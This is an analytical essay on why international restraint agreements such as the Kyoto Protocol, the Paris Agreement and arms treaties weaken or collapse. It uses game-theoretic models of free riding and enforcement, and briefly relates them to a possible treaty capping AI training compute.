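# Why collective-action agreements collapse, and what that means for agreements on AI

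## How agreements hold without an enforcer, and what counts as collapse

States sometimes agree to limit something that each would rather go on doing, such as building battleships, burning coal or developing biological weapons. Each accepts the limit because the others do. Some of these agreements last for decades, but others lose an essential member, or stay on the books while a party (a state that the treaty legally binds) secretly breaks them. A treaty to limit advanced AI, for instance through a compute cap (an agreed upper limit on the computing power used to train an AI model), would face the same difficulties, and most of the evidence on how such agreements fail comes from the older ones.

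The underlying problem is the collective-action problem, in which all parties gain if all restrain themselves, but each gains more by cheating. The standard model is a game called the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, working with the American research institute RAND, tried it out in 1950 by having two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). In the version below, states A and B each choose between restraint and cheating. Each cell gives A's payoff first, then B's.

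| | B restrains itself | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A cheats** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains itself, A gets 3 for doing the same and 5 for cheating. If B cheats, A gets 0 for restraint and 1 for cheating. So A does better by cheating whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore cheat and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters in a single round. Their sizes also matter when the game repeats.

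Two companies in this position could sign a contract, and a court could deter them from breaking it with any fine above 2. States have no such court. According to a study of environmental treaties by the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, an injured state can go to the International Court of Justice, but nobody can force the offender to defend itself there or accept the punishment if it loses. A treaty therefore has to be a self-enforcing agreement, which each party prefers to keep even though no outside authority can make it do so.

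### What makes restraint last

In a single round of the game above, no agreement is self-enforcing. But states usually deal with each other again, which changes their incentives, because a state that cheats now can lose the other's restraint later.

Let δ (delta) be the weight that a state puts on the next round's payoff compared with this round's, somewhere between 0 and 1. It can stand for patience or for the chance that there will be a next round at all; the mathematics is the same either way. Suppose both states follow a rule that game theorists call grim trigger: restrain yourself until the other side cheats, then never again. A state that keeps to the agreement for good expects

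3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

A state that cheats now gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Restraint is at least as good when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, and so

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The numerator is how much more a party gets in one round by cheating than by complying. The denominator is the difference between its payoff from cheating in that round and its payoff in a round after the agreement has broken down. When δ is 0.6, restraint is worth 7.5 and cheating 6.5. When δ is 0.4, cheating is worth more, at about 5.7 compared with 5 for restraint.

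The formula shows how an agreement can fail. If the temptation grows from 5 to 9, the threshold rises to 0.75. If a party finds a better outside option, so that having no agreement is worth 2 to it instead of 1, the threshold is two-thirds, and at 3 no amount of patience will keep it in the agreement. If the other side takes two rounds to notice cheating instead of one, the threshold rises to about 0.71. A shorter horizon lowers δ itself, because a government that expects to lose office next year, or expects the treaty to be irrelevant by then, has less to fear from retaliation. Payoffs can also change after signing, which leaves a party unable to promise credibly today what it will want to do later (a commitment problem).

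Knowing when the game will end is worse still for cooperation, at least in theory. If both players know which round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it. Nothing they do in the second-to-last round can then affect the last, so they cheat there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Real players cooperate more than this predicts. Flood and Dresher's two colleagues did not cheat in every one of their hundred rounds, and later theorists showed that if players think there is even a small chance the other will reciprocate, that can be enough to keep them cooperating until near the end.

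Meeting the condition makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. Two states that both cheat in every round are also in equilibrium, since neither gains by being the only one to stop. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, repeated play also supports practically any mixture of cooperation and cheating in between. The parties therefore need some way to reach mutual restraint, usually negotiation.

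Patience can make an agreement harder to reach. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, modelled two states that must first settle which of two deals to adopt and then keep it. The longer the deal will last, the more it is worth holding out for better terms. In the model, the gain from getting the better deal is the yearly difference between the two deals divided by the discount rate, so an advantage of 1 a year is worth 20 to a state that discounts the future at 5 percent and 100 to one that discounts it at 1 percent. Very patient states could therefore keep almost any bargain but may take a very long time to strike one. Fearon also finds that lopsided deals are harder to sustain, because the state with the worse terms has more reason to renege. That reason is stronger the more powerful the state is, meaning the less it loses when cooperation fails.

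Agreements are harder still to sustain among many parties. The FAO study works through an example of ten identical countries that share a polluted resource. Countries inside the agreement cut pollution by the amount that is best for the members jointly, while each country outside does what is best for itself. The agreement is stable if no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join. With three members, each member earns 4,600 and each outsider 6,200. A fourth country would earn 5,600 by joining, which is more than the three members were earning but less than the 6,200 it earns by staying out, so the agreement stops at three. Total benefits are 38,000 with no agreement, 57,200 with three members, and 200,000 if all ten cooperate.

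In the same model, repetition can sustain full cooperation among any number of countries if δ is at least one half and they follow grim trigger, under which any cheating ends cooperation for good. But this threat is hard to believe. Once a country has cheated, everyone, including the punishers, would be better off forgetting it and starting again, and a would-be cheat knows this. If we count only punishments that countries would actually carry out, large groups struggle to cooperate even when they are extremely patient. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) finds in both a one-off and a repeated model that when many countries share a resource, such agreements can do little to improve on no cooperation. These models are special cases, as the FAO study concedes, and real countries are not identical. The models also give little reason to doubt a treaty between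 two nuclear powers, where each side provides half of the total restraint and would notice at once if the other stopped, if it can observe this.

### Joining and leaving a treaty

A state usually becomes legally bound by a multilateral treaty in two steps, signature and then ratification. Under most such treaties, signing does not make the state a party, according to the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012), but it does oblige the state not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. To ratify, the state gets whatever approval its own constitution requires, then declares its consent to be bound in a document deposited with the treaty's official keeper, often the UN Secretary-General. There is generally no deadline for ratifying, so a state can remain a signatory indefinitely without becoming a party. A state that never signed can often join in one step, called accession.

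Ratifying a treaty is difficult in the United States. The President submits it to the Senate, where the Foreign Relations Committee may decline to act on it, leaving it pending from one Congress to the next. If the treaty reaches a final vote, two-thirds of the senators present must agree to a resolution of ratification, as the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) explains. With all 100 present, 34 can block it. A successful vote only gives the President permission to ratify the treaty. Presidents can avoid the vote by concluding an executive agreement, which does not go to the Senate, according to the National Archives' *Locating Information on Historical Treaties in U.S. Senate Records*.

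A treaty becomes binding on its parties when it enters into force, and its text sets the conditions for that. The statute of the International Criminal Court needed sixty ratifications. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests must be ratified by every state on a specified list, and it has never entered into force. This rule protects each state from being bound while its rivals are not, but it also lets any state on the list keep the treaty from taking effect for all the others.

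Leaving a treaty is often simple, because many treaties contain a clause that lets a party withdraw lawfully, usually after a notice period. If a treaty has no such clause, the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) allows a party to leave with the consent of all the parties. It also allows withdrawal on twelve months' notice if the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw.

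### Four outcomes with one name

The simplest thing people call collapse is formal termination, when the text stops binding anyone because it expires, the parties replace it, or one side of a two-party agreement withdraws. Termination isn't necessarily a failure, since a treaty can run its full term and do everything its parties wanted.

A treaty with many members remains legally in force when an essential party leaves. A party is essential if the others' restraint achieves little without it, or if they will give up their own restraint once it has gone. According to the United Nations handbook, even if the number of parties later falls below the minimum needed to bring the treaty into force, the treaty continues unless it provides otherwise.

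Secret violation is harder to spot, because no member has left and the annual meetings go ahead. Violations also vary in severity. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, two American aircraft carriers weighed close to 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, and one Japanese cruiser was 20 percent over its announced size. Few would call the extra 3,000 tons a collapse, but a hidden weapons programme under a treaty that bans the weapon altogether could count as one.

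The last kind is a treaty that everybody keeps because it requires so little. Some scholars had found that states mostly comply with treaties and had concluded that punishment hardly matters. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* that states choose which treaties to sign. States may comply because they chose undemanding ones, just as a school orchestra that stops rehearsing may still make few mistakes if it switches to easier music. To judge cooperation, one has to measure its depth, which the paper defines as how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

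In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent. The threat of a two-round punishment is enough to sustain a 5 percent cut. Even if punishment lasts forever, the deepest cut the model supports is about 37 percent, although the countries are assumed to value the next round almost as much as the current one (δ = 0.95). Several Cold War arms treaties also look shallow, in that they required little change. The 1972 interim agreement on strategic weapons froze land-based missile launchers when the United States had none under construction, and its successor left room for the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent.

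The argument's weakness is that nobody can observe what states would have done without an agreement. START looks like deep cooperation, since it cut strategic warheads by about 40 percent, yet it had no provision for punishment. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet system that would have built and kept those warheads was disappearing anyway. They may be right, but one could say something similar about almost any successful treaty. Even so, their narrower point holds, and a high compliance rate alone is very weak evidence that an agreement restrains anyone. Fearon gives another reason for caution, since states that expect to be unable to enforce a deal have no incentive to negotiate seriously, so the hardest cases never appear in the record.

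An agreement has collapsed when it fails to restrain the actors that matter, whether or not its text stays in force. Under this definition, a treaty with nearly two hundred contented members may have collapsed, while one that expires after doing its work has not. Shallow treaties are hard to classify because they may never have restrained anyone.

The main cases vary a good deal in size and subject.

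| Agreement | Aim | Parties | Dates | How it failed or was weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Cap the tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers | United States, British Empire, Japan, France, Italy | Signed 1922; in force 1923–1936 | Japan gave notice in 1934; treaty ended |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Ban biological weapons | Nearly all states | Signed 1972; in force since 1975 | Secret Soviet programme; text still in force |
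| ABM Treaty | Limit defences against ballistic missiles | United States, Soviet Union (later Russia) | Signed and in force 1972; ended 2002 | Lawful US withdrawal |
| INF Treaty | Eliminate ground-launched missiles of intermediate range | United States, Soviet Union (later Russia) | Signed 1987; in force 1988–2019 | US charge of Russian violation, which Russia denied; US withdrawal |
| Kyoto Protocol | Cut industrialised countries' greenhouse gas emissions | Nearly all states, but not the United States | Adopted 1997; in force since 2005; last targets ended 2020 | No US ratification; Canada left; Japan and Russia took no second-round targets |
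| New START | Cap deployed strategic nuclear weapons | United States, Russia | Signed 2010; in force 2011–2026 | Russian suspension in 2023; expiry |
| Paris Agreement | Limit global warming through national pledges | Nearly all states | Adopted 2015; in force since 2016 | US departure in 2020, return in 2021, second departure in 2026; still in force |

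## Free riding and the Kyoto Protocol's loss of major emitters

Free riding means benefiting from others' restraint without sharing the burden, and few problems are as prone to it as climate change. A ton of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it is emitted, so a country benefits from other countries' cuts whether or not it makes any itself. The Kyoto Protocol, adopted in 1997, set binding limits on greenhouse gas emissions. The United States never ratified it, Canada withdrew, and Japan and Russia remained parties but took on no targets after 2012.

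### Why the coalition stops at three

A model in Barrett's *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1997) shows why a large coalition is so hard to hold together. Imagine 100 identical countries, each of which either cuts its emissions or carries on as before. Cutting costs a country 2.5, and each cut is worth 1 to every country, including the one that makes it. If z countries cut, each of them ends up with z − 2.5 and each of the others with z. (Barrett's own examples use different numbers, but the reasoning is the same.)

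| Countries that cut | Payoff to each country that cuts | Payoff to each country that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 99 | 96.5 | 99 |
| 100 | 97.5 | – |

Each country first decides whether to join a treaty. The members then decide together whether to cut emissions, and each outsider decides for itself. An outsider never cuts, because it would give up 2.5 to gain 1. Two members wouldn't cut either, because each would end up with −0.5 instead of the 0 it gets by doing nothing. Three members would cut, because each would end up with 0.5.

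Three members will also stay together, because if one leaves, the other two stop cutting and the leaver's payoff drops from 0.5 to 0. But the treaty can't grow beyond three. An outsider already gets 3 and would get only 1.5 as the fourth member. In any treaty with four or more members, a country does better by leaving, because the others go on cutting without it. Even when all hundred countries are members, each gets 97.5 but would get 99 as the only outsider. A treaty with one or two members achieves nothing, but Barrett assumes that a country joins if it loses nothing by doing so, so such a treaty grows to three. The total gain is then 292.5, or 3 percent of the 9,750 that full cooperation would produce.

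The hundred countries could agree that if anyone leaves, everyone stops cutting emissions. Like grim trigger, this threat is hard to believe, because after one departure the other 99 would get 96.5 each by carrying on and nothing by stopping. Barrett's result depends on his assumption that they would carry on. Without it, the model can sustain full cooperation.

The number of countries in a stable treaty is the smallest whole number above the ratio of cost to benefit. If cutting emissions costs 99.5 instead of 2.5, it pays only when all hundred countries do it. Any departure would end the treaty, so nobody leaves, but each country gains just 0.5 from cooperating. In Barrett's model, a treaty can keep nearly every country in only when there is little to gain from having it.

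The model's other assumptions matter too. It treats all countries as identical, so none is like the United States or China, whose cuts count for far more than most. It treats each further cut as worth as much as the one before. Members can punish a country for leaving only by stopping their own cuts, because the model has no trade sanctions. It also leaves out payments to reluctant countries. It assumes that members keep their promises, but this matters less than it might seem. At worst, a cheating member behaves as it would outside the treaty, so a threat strong enough to stop countries leaving will also stop them cheating.

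### The Senate and the American exit

In 1995 the parties to the UN's 1992 climate convention agreed to negotiate new limits for industrialised countries and to exempt developing countries from any new commitments. Before the negotiators had finished, the U.S. Senate objected in *S. Res. 98* (1997), usually called the Byrd–Hagel resolution after two of its sponsors. It said the United States should not sign a climate agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or one that limited industrialised countries' emissions unless developing countries took on scheduled commitments in the same period. The resolution passed on 25 July 1997 by 95 votes to 0, with five senators not voting, as the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997) records. It had no legal force, but no senator had voted against its conditions, and 34 senators are enough to block a treaty.

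The protocol that governments adopted in Kyoto that December failed the first condition. It gave targets to just under forty industrialised countries and none to developing countries. Together, the industrialised countries were to cut their emissions to about 5 percent below 1990 levels, on average over 2008–12. The target was a 7 percent cut for the United States, 8 percent for the European Union's members jointly, and 6 percent each for Japan and Canada. Russia only had to stay at its 1990 level. A country that missed its target at home could buy unused entitlements from another or get credit for paying for cuts elsewhere. The Clinton administration signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate.

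President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol in March 2001, two months after taking office. In the White House's *Text of a Letter from the President* (2001), he objected that the protocol exempted 80 percent of the world, including China and India, and would seriously harm the US economy. He also cited the Senate's 95–0 vote. A year later, his administration offered a voluntary target instead, to reduce emissions per dollar of output by 18 percent over ten years. It expected a 14 percent fall with no new effort.

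Free riding may not be the right name for the US refusal. Bush was complaining about other countries' free riding, and a government that saw no value in cutting emissions would also have refused. In the letter, he called the science of climate change incomplete, so doubt about the benefits may have played a part. Still, the United States faced the incentive described in the model. It would have borne the whole cost of its own cuts while sharing the benefit with everyone, and it could stay out and still benefit fully from other countries' cuts.

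China and India ratified the protocol, but Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that developing countries joined only because it required no cuts from them. They had a reasonable case for the exemption, since rich countries had put most of the greenhouse gases into the atmosphere. But the exemption makes the large number of parties a poor measure of how many countries were limiting their emissions.

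### What the other ratifications cost

The protocol could enter into force only if at least 55 states ratified it, including industrialised countries that accounted for at least 55 percent of all industrialised countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The United States alone accounted for 36 percent of those emissions. Without it, the other industrialised countries could reach at most 64 percent, only nine percentage points above the threshold. According to *The evolution of a climate regime* (Babiker, Jacoby and colleagues, 2002), this gave Japan and Russia each an effective veto and gave smaller countries such as Canada leverage too.

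Canada and Japan now had more reason to worry about leakage, where emissions cuts in one country cause emissions to rise in another. If a country makes its steel or aluminium producers pay for their emissions, some production moves to countries without limits. (AI training could move in a similar way if a large country stayed outside a compute cap.) Leakage makes free riding worse than in the simple model, because outsiders gain business as well as a better climate, and their added emissions cancel some of the members' cuts. A large trading partner's refusal therefore raises the cost of joining for everyone else.

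The remaining governments settled the terms at two meetings in 2001, in Bonn and Marrakech. They let countries count carbon absorbed by existing forests and soils, known as sinks, towards their targets. The European Union had fiercely opposed these credits the year before, when the United States asked for them, but it now gave them freely to Canada, Japan and Russia. Japan's share was 13 million tons of carbon a year. Russia asked for a further 15.4 million at Marrakech and got it. The negotiators also dropped a proposed numerical limit on how much of its target a country could meet by buying entitlements from abroad.

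Russia and Ukraine had many surplus emission entitlements to sell. Their targets allowed them to emit as much as in 1990, but their industries had shrunk after the Soviet Union broke up, and their emissions had fallen far below that level without any climate policy. Critics call these entitlements "hot air". A country that buys them can meet its target without either country reducing its emissions, since the seller wasn't going to use them.

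The American exit also removed the largest buyer of emissions entitlements. Babiker and colleagues used a model of the world economy to estimate emissions trading in 2010. Under the original terms, the United States would have bought $16 billion of the roughly $25 billion of entitlements traded each year. Without the United States, and with the new credits for carbon sinks, sellers in the former Soviet Union would earn about $0.5 billion a year instead of nearly $20 billion.

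The same model gives estimates of how much the targets weakened for the European Union, Japan and the other wealthy countries still facing a limit. To meet the original targets at home, they would have had to cut emissions about 14 percent below the 2000 level. With trading and the United States taking part, the required cut was just over 2 percent. Under the terms agreed at Marrakech, with all the surplus on sale, their emissions could grow by about 9 percent. The price of emitting a ton of carbon would be below $5, compared with more than $100 in Europe under the original targets without trading. If Russia and Ukraine restricted their sales to push up the price, the wealthy countries' emissions would have to stay near the 2000 level. These were forecasts, but other modellers reached similar results. The IPCC (2007), the UN's scientific panel on climate change, concluded that the countries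 with targets could probably meet them as a group with "virtually no effort".

Russia ratified in November 2004, and the protocol entered into force early the next year.

### Canada's exit and the second round

By 2005 some parties' emissions were far above their targets and others' were far below. The figures here come from a table in Barrett's 2008 paper and leave out forests and other land use. The gap between emissions and target is in percentage points of base-year emissions (the base year is usually 1990).

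| Country | Target | Change by 2005 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | −6% | +25.3% | 31.3 above |
| New Zealand | 0% | +24.7% | 24.7 above |
| United States (not a party) | −7% | +16.3% | 23.3 above |
| Japan | −6% | +6.9% | 12.9 above |
| European Union (15 members, joint target) | −8% | −1.5% | 6.5 above |
| Russia | 0% | −28.7% | 28.7 below |
| Ukraine | 0% | −54.7% | 54.7 below |

Barrett warns that the gaps mostly reflect where countries started, and Russia's has little to do with climate policy, so they are not a good ranking of effort. Accounting rules also make a big difference. Australia was 17.6 points above its target with land use excluded and 3.5 points below it with land use included.

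Canada had ratified without adopting the policies it needed to comply. The government that ratified expected emissions to be 45 percent above the target in 2010, and its successor abandoned the target. Canada could still have complied by buying emission entitlements from other countries, but it would have been paying to meet a target that the United States had refused.

Kyoto's penalty for missing an emissions target gave countries little reason to comply. A country that exceeded its target by 100 tons in the first period had to make up 130 tons in the next. Babiker and colleagues point out that this amounts to a loan at just over 5 percent interest a year. Barrett objects that the offender has to punish itself. A country must consent to its next target, so it can hold out for one generous enough to cancel the penalty, or it can miss that target too and carry the penalty forward. The protocol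 also had to be amended before any penalty could be legally binding, and by 2008 the parties had not adopted an amendment.

Other parties could also suspend an offender's right to trade entitlements, but that would hurt some of them, because barring a large seller raises the price for buyers and barring a large buyer lowers it for sellers. *Enforcing the Kyoto Protocol* (2007) finds that the penalties, even if applied, would bring a country back into compliance only in exceptional circumstances.

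Canada gave notice in December 2011 that it was withdrawing from the Kyoto Protocol. The withdrawal took effect a year later, about two weeks before the end of the period in which Canada was going to miss its target.

In December 2012, the remaining parties met in Doha and agreed on a second round of targets for 2013–20, averaging 18 percent below 1990 levels. Japan and Russia took no targets. The countries that did take them produced only around 15 percent of world emissions. The agreement limited the use of surplus entitlements from the first period, which totaled 14.1 billion tons according to *Empty targets* (2019), a report by the campaign group Carbon Market Watch. The Doha amendment took so long to gather enough ratifications that it entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered. By then governments had moved on to the Paris Agreement. Kyoto was still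 in force, but it had collapsed in the sense used here, because most large emitters were either outside it or had no target under it.

### What the first round achieved

Kyoto's defenders can point to its compliance record. *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) used final emissions data for 2008–12 and found that only nine of the 36 countries that took part fully emitted more than their targets allowed. Those nine complied after buying credits. As a group, the 36 countries beat their targets by 2.4 billion tons of carbon dioxide equivalent a year.

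This perfect record leaves out the United States and Canada, the two countries most likely to have missed their targets. Shishlov and colleagues estimate that the group would still have met its combined target if both had participated, though its margin would have shrunk by about 1 billion tons a year, to 1.4 billion. The margin was so large mainly because of surplus entitlements, which account for 2.2 billion tons of it. Land-use accounting contributed another 0.4 billion. The group would still have complied if only one of these had been removed, but together they are larger than the whole margin. This result is close to what the modellers had expected in 2002, and it illustrates the argument by Downs and colleagues that high compliance may only mean that a treaty requires little.

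Measuring Kyoto's effect on emissions requires an estimate of what they would have been without it. One common method compares how emissions changed in countries with commitments and in countries without them. *Did the Kyoto Protocol fail* (Grunewald and Martinez-Zarzoso, 2016) used this method and found that commitments reduced emissions by about 7 percent. *International environment agreements and emissions reduction* (Nguyen, Ngo and Tiwari, 2026) found a reduction of around 9 percent for the protocol and no clear effect from the Doha round. The 9 percent estimate is hard to interpret because it measures the effect of ratifying, and many of the countries that ratified, including China, had no target.

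Almer and Winkler (2015), in *Analysing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies*, argue that the reductions found this way are an illusion. The comparison only works if both groups would have followed the same trend without the treaty. But before 1997, emissions were already growing much faster in developing countries than in rich ones, so rich countries would have appeared to do better anyway. Almer and Winkler compared each of 15 Western countries with targets to a weighted average of places without targets whose emissions had moved in step with that country's before the treaty. In one version they used American states, which resemble the countries with targets more closely than developing countries do. They found no significant and lasting effect in any of the 15, whether they dated the treaty's effect from 1997, from ratification or from its entry into force. The method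 did detect the effect of the Soviet collapse on Poland's emissions, so it can pick up a large change. In the published version (2017), they more cautiously report "very little evidence" of a reduction.

Maamoun (2019), in *The Kyoto protocol*, used a more general version of the same technique and reached the opposite conclusion. Climate Foresight's *Yes, it was a success* reports her estimate that emissions were about 7 percent lower than they would have been without the protocol. The evidence is therefore consistent with anything from no measurable effect to a reduction of several percent in the countries with targets. Part of any reduction may also be leakage, meaning emissions that moved abroad, because these studies count only what a country emits at home and not the emissions from making the goods it imports.

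The best evidence that some countries did more than the treaty forced them to comes from Europe. Bayer and Aklin (2020), in *The European Union emissions trading system reduced CO2*, estimate that the EU's carbon market cut CO2 emissions by about 1.2 billion tons between 2008 and 2016, almost half of the reduction that EU governments had promised under Kyoto. It is debatable how much credit the protocol deserves, since the EU might have built a carbon market without it. Unlike Kyoto, the EU also has a court that can fine its member states, so the allocation of cuts among them did not have to be self-enforcing.

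### Trade penalties as enforcement

Barrett (2008) argues that a climate treaty must simultaneously attract wide participation, make its members comply and require deep cuts. Improving one of these tends to weaken another. Kyoto's history fits this pattern. The concessions of 2001 brought in Japan and Russia but weakened the targets. Cheap surplus entitlements made it easy for countries to comply without cutting emissions. Canada faced a demanding target and left. Stavins (2003), in *Increasing Participation and Compliance in International Climate Change Agreements*, compared Kyoto with thirteen alternative designs and found a similar trade-off. Designs that would cut emissions cheaply were unlikely to attract and hold members, while those that states would probably carry out were costly ways to cut emissions.

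Barrett's example of an agreement that does manage all three is the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel. The European Union complained, and a WTO panel and then an appeals panel ruled against the tariffs. When the United States kept them, WTO rules allowed the EU to retaliate, and it prepared tariffs on politically sensitive goods such as citrus fruit from Florida, a state that Bush needed to win in 2004. Bush lifted the steel tariffs in December 2003, shortly before the EU's were due to begin. Neither side considered leaving the WTO, since a country outside it could lose the low tariffs that members give each other.

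The threat worked because trade takes place between pairs of countries, so the EU could shut out American oranges without closing its market to anyone else. It can't withhold a stable climate from the United States alone, because emitting more in response to American emissions would also harm every other country and its own citizens. This is why the members of Barrett's coalition can't credibly threaten to stop cutting emissions.

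A climate treaty could borrow trade penalties, however, much as the Montreal Protocol of 1987 had done. The protocol phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and bans members from trading them, or products containing them, with non-members. Barrett credits this threat with much of the treaty's near-universal membership, and by 2008 nobody had needed to carry it out. The threat was believable because the ban protected members' own industries from leakage. Rich countries also paid poorer ones for the cost of complying. But ozone depletion was an easier problem to solve, because the chemicals were cheap to replace and the damage from them was so serious that, by Barrett's reckoning, every industrial country would have wanted to ban them even if no other country did. Montreal shows that trade penalties can bring in the last reluctant countries, but it is weaker evidence that they could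 have led the United States to limit its carbon dioxide emissions.

Trade restrictions are also harder to apply to carbon dioxide. Nearly every product involves some emissions, and two identical steel beams can differ greatly in how much carbon dioxide their makers released. The Montreal Protocol's negotiators planned to ban goods made with ozone-depleting chemicals even if the goods no longer contained any, but gave up because it was impracticable. A climate treaty could avoid calculating each product's emissions by threatening outsiders with broad tariffs, but harsher threats are less believable, and a country that considers the treaty unfair may start a trade war. Governments that expect real penalties may also insist on weaker targets to avoid them.

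The WTO itself depended on the consent of its most powerful members. The United States spent years blocking new appointments to the WTO's appeals body, and in December 2019 the body no longer had enough members to hear cases. A country that lost a case could then delay lawful retaliation by appealing to a body that was unable to rule.

Barrett proposes splitting the climate problem up and using trade penalties where they are most likely to work. His main example is aluminium. Twelve countries made 82 percent of it when he was writing, and producers compete in a world market, so members of an aluminium agreement would have good reason to keep out metal from countries that ignored its standard. Poorer countries would get help with the cost, as they did under the Montreal Protocol. The approach would work much less well for power stations, which emit far more, because countries rarely trade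 electricity and a trade ban would have very little effect. For power stations, he would leave enforcement to each country's own government.

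## Whether the Paris Agreement survives the departure of the United States

Kyoto's negotiators negotiated binding emission limits for rich countries. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, nearly every country, including China and India, has a climate target, but each government sets its own. The United States has left this agreement twice, most recently in January 2026, and the other parties carried on both times. How much that proves depends on how much the agreement was restraining them.

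### How pledge and review works

The Paris design is known as pledge and review because each party sets its own target and reports on it for collective review. The process runs in five-year cycles.

Each government starts by writing a national climate pledge, which the agreement calls a nationally determined contribution (NDC). The government chooses the base year, the strictness and the type of target, so one country may promise an absolute cut in emissions and another a cut per unit of economic output. A new pledge is due every five years and should go further than the last one and reflect the country's "highest possible ambition", but nobody has the authority to rule that a pledge falls short.

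Every two years, parties report their emissions and their progress. Experts check the reports and other governments can ask questions, but the rules forbid the experts to judge whether the pledge itself is adequate. The first reports were due at the end of 2024. Nearly two years later some parties still hadn't filed one, judging by a draft text from the November 2026 climate summit, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), which encouraged them to do so as soon as possible. (The poorest countries and small island states may report when they choose.)

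Every five years, countries add up their efforts in a global stocktake and compare the total with the agreement's goal of keeping warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and trying to limit it to 1.5°C. The stocktake doesn't grade individual countries. The first one ended in Dubai in 2023 with a call for countries to transition away from fossil fuels. Governments are supposed to take the result of each stocktake into account in their next pledges.

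The Paris Agreement is a treaty, and parts of it are legally binding. A party must submit a pledge, report on it and pursue policies aimed at achieving it. The party has no legal duty to meet the pledge. A committee can look into a party's failure to submit a pledge or report, but the treaty requires the committee to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". Rich countries must also provide money to help poorer ones, but the agreement doesn't set an amount for each country.

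The US Senate's likely opposition was one reason for this mixture. A treaty with binding emission targets would almost certainly have needed the Senate's consent, and too few senators supported one. In the last hours of the Paris conference, American officials noticed that the final text said rich countries "shall" take on economy-wide targets, and they got the word changed to "should". President Obama brought the United States into the accord by executive agreement in 2016, without a Senate vote.

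### Two exits and one return

Article 28 of the Paris Agreement lets a party withdraw by written notice, without giving a reason, once the agreement has been in force for that party for three years. The withdrawal takes effect a year after the notice, or later if the party chooses. A party that leaves the underlying 1992 UN climate convention also leaves the Paris Agreement.

| Step | Notice or acceptance deposited | In effect |
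|---|---|---|
| First exit from Paris | 4 November 2019 | 4 November 2020 |
| Return to Paris | 20 January 2021 | 19 February 2021 |
| Second exit from Paris | 27 January 2025 | 27 January 2026 |
| Exit from the UN climate convention | 27 February 2026 | 27 February 2027 |

President Trump announced the first exit in June 2017, but the agreement had been in force for less than a year and he had to wait until November 2019 to give notice. The exit took effect the day after the election that he lost to Joe Biden. Biden applied to rejoin on his first day in office, and the United States was out of the agreement for only 107 days.

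The waiting period gave no such protection the second time, because it had run out in 2024. Trump gave notice a week after his second inauguration, and the exit took effect a year later (United Nations' *United States of America* (2025)). If a president rejoined early in 2029, the new three-year wait would end in 2032, and a successor who took office in January 2033 could give notice immediately. The clause protects a new agreement against early withdrawal but does little when a country's governments alternate between joining and leaving.

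The exit from the convention is a bigger step. On 7 January 2026, Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 international organisations and treaties, including the convention and the UN's climate science panel, according to Widawsky's *STATEMENT* (2026). The United States gave formal notice on 27 February, and the withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). In early December 2026 the United States is therefore still a party, with less than three months left. E&E News' *Clock starts ticking for US withdrawal from climate treaty* (2026) calls the exit unprecedented.

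Rejoining will be harder after that date. A country can rejoin the Paris Agreement 30 days after depositing the required document, but only if it is a party to the convention, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) explains. Rejoining the convention takes another 90 days. The Senate approved the convention in 1992, and legal scholars disagree about whether a president could rely on that approval to rejoin. If a president could, the United States could be back in both treaties in about four months. Otherwise, the Senate would have to approve the convention again, and 34 senators could block it, keeping the country out of both. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, said in November 2026 that her party's midterm gains could help prepare for a return. But she expected a broader American return to climate leadership to require a Democratic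 administration in 2029.

### How the agreement could lose its largest economy

The American exit from Kyoto gave Russia and Japan leverage over whether the protocol entered into force, and removed the largest buyer of emission entitlements. The Paris Agreement is already in force and remains so when a party leaves. No country's pledge legally depends on another's, and the agreement has no large market that needs American buyers.

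It is hard to imagine how the Paris Agreement would formally end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveyed the exit terms of several arms control and environmental treaties, including Paris, and found that none sets out criteria for ending the whole treaty. The terms mainly deal with the departure of a single state.

The United States also gives up very little by leaving. It no longer has to file pledges and reports, but the agreement never set a binding limit on its emissions, so it did not breach one when its emissions rose in 2025, while it was still a party. They rose by 133 million tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, far more than any other country's, according to UN figures in ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026). Higher electricity demand and a revival of coal power caused the increase.

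### Participation

The United States was still the only country that had ever quit the Paris Agreement when its second exit took effect, Schonhardt (2026) reported in *So long, Paris*. But membership is a slow indicator, because the notice period meant that a government that decided to leave in 2026 couldn't be out until 2027.

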